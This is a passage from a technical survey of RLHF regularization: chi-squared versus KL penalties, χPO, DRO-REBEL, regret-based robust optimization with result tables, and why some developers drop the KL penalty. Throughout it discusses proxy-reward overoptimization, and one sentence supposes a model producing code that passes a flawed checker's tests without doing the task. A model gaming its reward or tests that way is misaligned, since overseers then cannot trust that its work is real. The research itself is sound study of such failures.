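A chi-squared penalty also sets a tighter limit than a KL penalty on how much more likely any one response can become. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β times the response's probability under π0. At β = 0.1 that is 11 times, compared with about 22,000 times for a KL penalty.

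Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a baseline response half the time, responses A and B once in 2,000 times each, and a worthless response otherwise. The baseline has a reward of 0.5. The developer knows that either A or B has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but there is a 14 percent chance that the comparisons include neither. Suppose the fitted reward model then favors B, and the truth is A. The table shows how often each policy gives B, and how much reward it loses compared with always giving the baseline. (The chi-squared penalty here is β/2 times the divergence.)

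| β | KL: chance of B | KL: loss | χ²: chance of B | χ²: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.030 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.067 | 0.35% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.478 | 0.60% | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.500 | 2.6% | 0.013 |

A KL penalty with β near 0.15 works tolerably well here, so the example mostly shows that a slightly weaker penalty fails. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no β works well.

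The χPO algorithm modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model by treating β·log(π/π0) as the reward. χPO instead uses β·(π/π0 + log(π/π0)), which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty plus a KL penalty. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the formula requires.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. With n comparisons, its shortfall relative to a policy π* shrinks as √((1 + χ²(π*||π0))/n), ignoring constants. The proof assumes that a single reward function explains people's choices. They also show that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular.

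One experiment compared χPO and DPO by training a billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging how often the summaries beat a baseline. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, a common setting, χPO won 56.5 percent of the time and DPO 55.8 percent, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 percent of the time and DPO 38.0 percent. At β = 0.005, χPO stayed between 50 and 53 percent, while DPO fell from 14.7 percent after one pass to 0.5 percent after four.

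These comparisons use the same β for both methods, although the χPO policy then stays much closer to π0. With well-chosen settings the methods perform about equally well, and Huang and colleagues' evidence better supports the claim that chi-squared is less sensitive to a weak penalty or too much training. Zhao and colleagues' results, discussed with the PAC-Bayes bounds, also qualify the case against KL, since pessimism about uncertain rewards can make up for KL's weaker penalty.

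### Applying a KL ball to the training data

Some researchers use DRO over a KL ball directly in training to guard against shifts in the data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) builds on an algorithm called REBEL. In each round, the language model writes two responses to every prompt and a reward model scores them. REBEL then trains the language model to make the change in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, divided by a step size η, match the difference in their scores. A perfect match gives KL-penalized choice with the policy from the start of the round as the reference and β = 1/η.

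The robust version, DRO-REBEL, replaces the average squared error of this match with its worst case over a ball of joint distributions of prompts, response pairs and score differences. For a KL ball, the worst case weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/λ), which is the usual tilt with a loss in place of a reward. If a tenth of the examples have a high loss and the rest share a low one, a radius of 0.1 raises the weight of the high-loss examples from 10 to about 26 percent, by the same arithmetic as the project's failure rate. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* applies the same tilt to spans of text within responses.

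DRO-REBEL therefore uses one KL term to limit the adversary's changes to the data and another, with its own coefficient, to limit each policy update.

Sahu and Wells prove that robust training can learn at the same rate as non-robust training. With linear rewards and sufficiently varied data, the squared error in the parameters shrinks as d/n in both cases, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples per round. A simpler proof gives the slower rate √(d/n), and for the KL ball its bound contains the factor exp(L/λ), where L is the largest possible loss. If L is 10λ, this factor is about 22,000. Sahu and Wells also report that DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods in tests with mixtures of preferences not seen in training.

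The protection applies to how well the policy fits the reward scores across prompts and users, but it doesn't correct the scores. A policy that closely matches a faulty reward model everywhere still has a low worst-case loss. The tilt may also give extra weight to examples whose scores are merely noisy.

### Worst-case regret

A robust method can also fail by being too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes minimizing worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case reward. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy under the same reward function.

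One model of reward error allows any distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the proxy. Only the average reward of each response affects the result, so the allowed distributions reduce to all lists of rewards whose absolute differences from the proxy add up to at most δ over the possible responses to a prompt.

For worst-case reward, the adversary spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of the policy's most common response. The value of a policy is then

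E_π[U] − δ·(the largest probability under π).

For worst-case regret, the adversary spends the budget on raising the reward of one response that scores well but that the policy seldom gives. The worst-case regret is

δ + max over responses i of (U_i − δ·π_i) − E_π[U].

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2:

| Budget δ | Best policy for worst-case reward | Best policy for worst-case regret |
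|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

Standard DRO divides the probability equally among the top few responses, however much their scores differ. Minimizing regret keeps more probability on the higher-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret-based policy achieves at least as much true reward as the DRO policy. That assumption is generous, though, because with a correct ranking the best policy would always give the top response.

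Neither policy depends on π0. As the budget grows, both approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which are gibberish. The training algorithm avoids this because it compares only 16 responses at a time, all sampled from the current policy. It adds a bonus to the proxy reward of responses that score well relative to how often the policy gives them.

In the best-performing version, the budget grows in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from π0. Wang and colleagues justify this with the Donsker–Varadhan bound on the proxy's average error, the same bound that gave the guarantee for a proxy reward.

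The experiment used a small reward model to train a language model with half a billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the "gold" reward, which stood in for true quality. The two reward models agreed on which of two responses was better 85.7 percent of the time. The comparison included PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts the size of each update, and GRPO, a variant that judges each response against others to the same prompt. The table gives each method's highest gold reward during training, measured as the improvement over the initial model.

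| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

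Standard DRO did worse than using no robust method, so guarding against the worst case can do more harm than the errors it prevents. The simpler regret method also fell short of GRPO, so the advantage of regret depends on which version is used. Wang and colleagues tried many settings for the regret method but ran DRO with a fixed budget, so the gap between 1.43 and 0.79 may partly reflect tuning. The methods performed about equally well when the proxy agreed with the gold model 95.2 percent of the time.

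A developer without a gold model also couldn't tell when training had reached the peak and should stop. Every run had a KL coefficient of zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the regret method beats an ordinary KL penalty.

### Does a KL penalty only limit the search?

Wang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, which they call "a last-resort hedge", because they prefer to correct the reward. The penalty is equivalent to maximizing the same proxy over policies within some distance of π0. If the proxy is wrong, they argue, the agent still maximizes a wrong reward, just over a smaller set of policies.

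But the same policy also maximizes the worst-case reward over the robust set for KL. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, so the fact that the penalty limits the search is no evidence that it fails to protect against reward errors.

Wang and colleagues' own use of the Donsker–Varadhan formula supports the penalty. Anyone who accepts KL divergence as a measure of how wrong the proxy may be will find it hard to dismiss a penalty that subtracts it.

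Their objection is more convincing as a claim that the KL penalty ignores some information about reward error. Suppose two responses have the same average score and the same probability under π0, but an ensemble of reward models agrees about one and disagrees about the other. A KL penalty treats them alike, whereas an entropic value computed from the ensemble would lower the reward of the disputed one. But the regret bonus would also treat them alike, because it depends only on the proxy score and the policy's probabilities. Using the extra information doesn't always help either, as both ensemble methods in the table did worse than GRPO. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, discussed in the previous section, gives better evidence that a corrected reward can replace the penalty.

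### Training without a reference penalty

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason, and Wang and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues used PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty, and performance kept improving as they scaled up training. Yu and colleagues removed the KL term from GRPO to train a model on long chains of reasoning, and argued that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it improves reasoning.

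If the penalty protects against a wrong reward, developers should weaken it as the reward becomes more accurate. When a program checks each answer without error, σ is zero and the chi-squared penalty vanishes. The error term in the KL guarantee is also zero at every β, so the weakest penalty gives the best guarantee. Dropping the penalty for checked answers therefore fits the chi-squared and KL versions of this explanation equally well.

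Results with learned rewards also fit the reward-error explanation. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the language model's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty on its actions. If that explanation is right, some penalty should become useful again when a flawed checker accepts code that passes the tests without doing the task.

Whether sampling error still justifies a penalty when answers are checked automatically depends on what the developer is sampling. The check removes the noise in human ratings, so a penalty meant to control that noise should no longer be needed. But the developer still trains on a limited number of prompts, and the model could do worse on new ones. A penalty meant to control this second error should depend on the number of prompts, not on whether a person or a program scores the answers. Developers who drop the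 penalty because the reward is checkable are therefore not using it to protect against having too few prompts.

Someone who used the penalty to guard against changes in the world, such as new kinds of user questions, would also have kept it, since checking today's answers doesn't prevent those changes. If the fluency explanation is right, developers would keep the penalty wherever the wording matters and the checker doesn't assess it. For a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer, they may not mind if the reasoning becomes hard to read.

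Developers also have practical reasons to drop the penalty. Computing it requires running a frozen copy of the original model alongside the one being trained. PPO and GRPO also restrict each update even without the penalty, which limits how fast the policy moves away from π0 but not how far it can eventually go.
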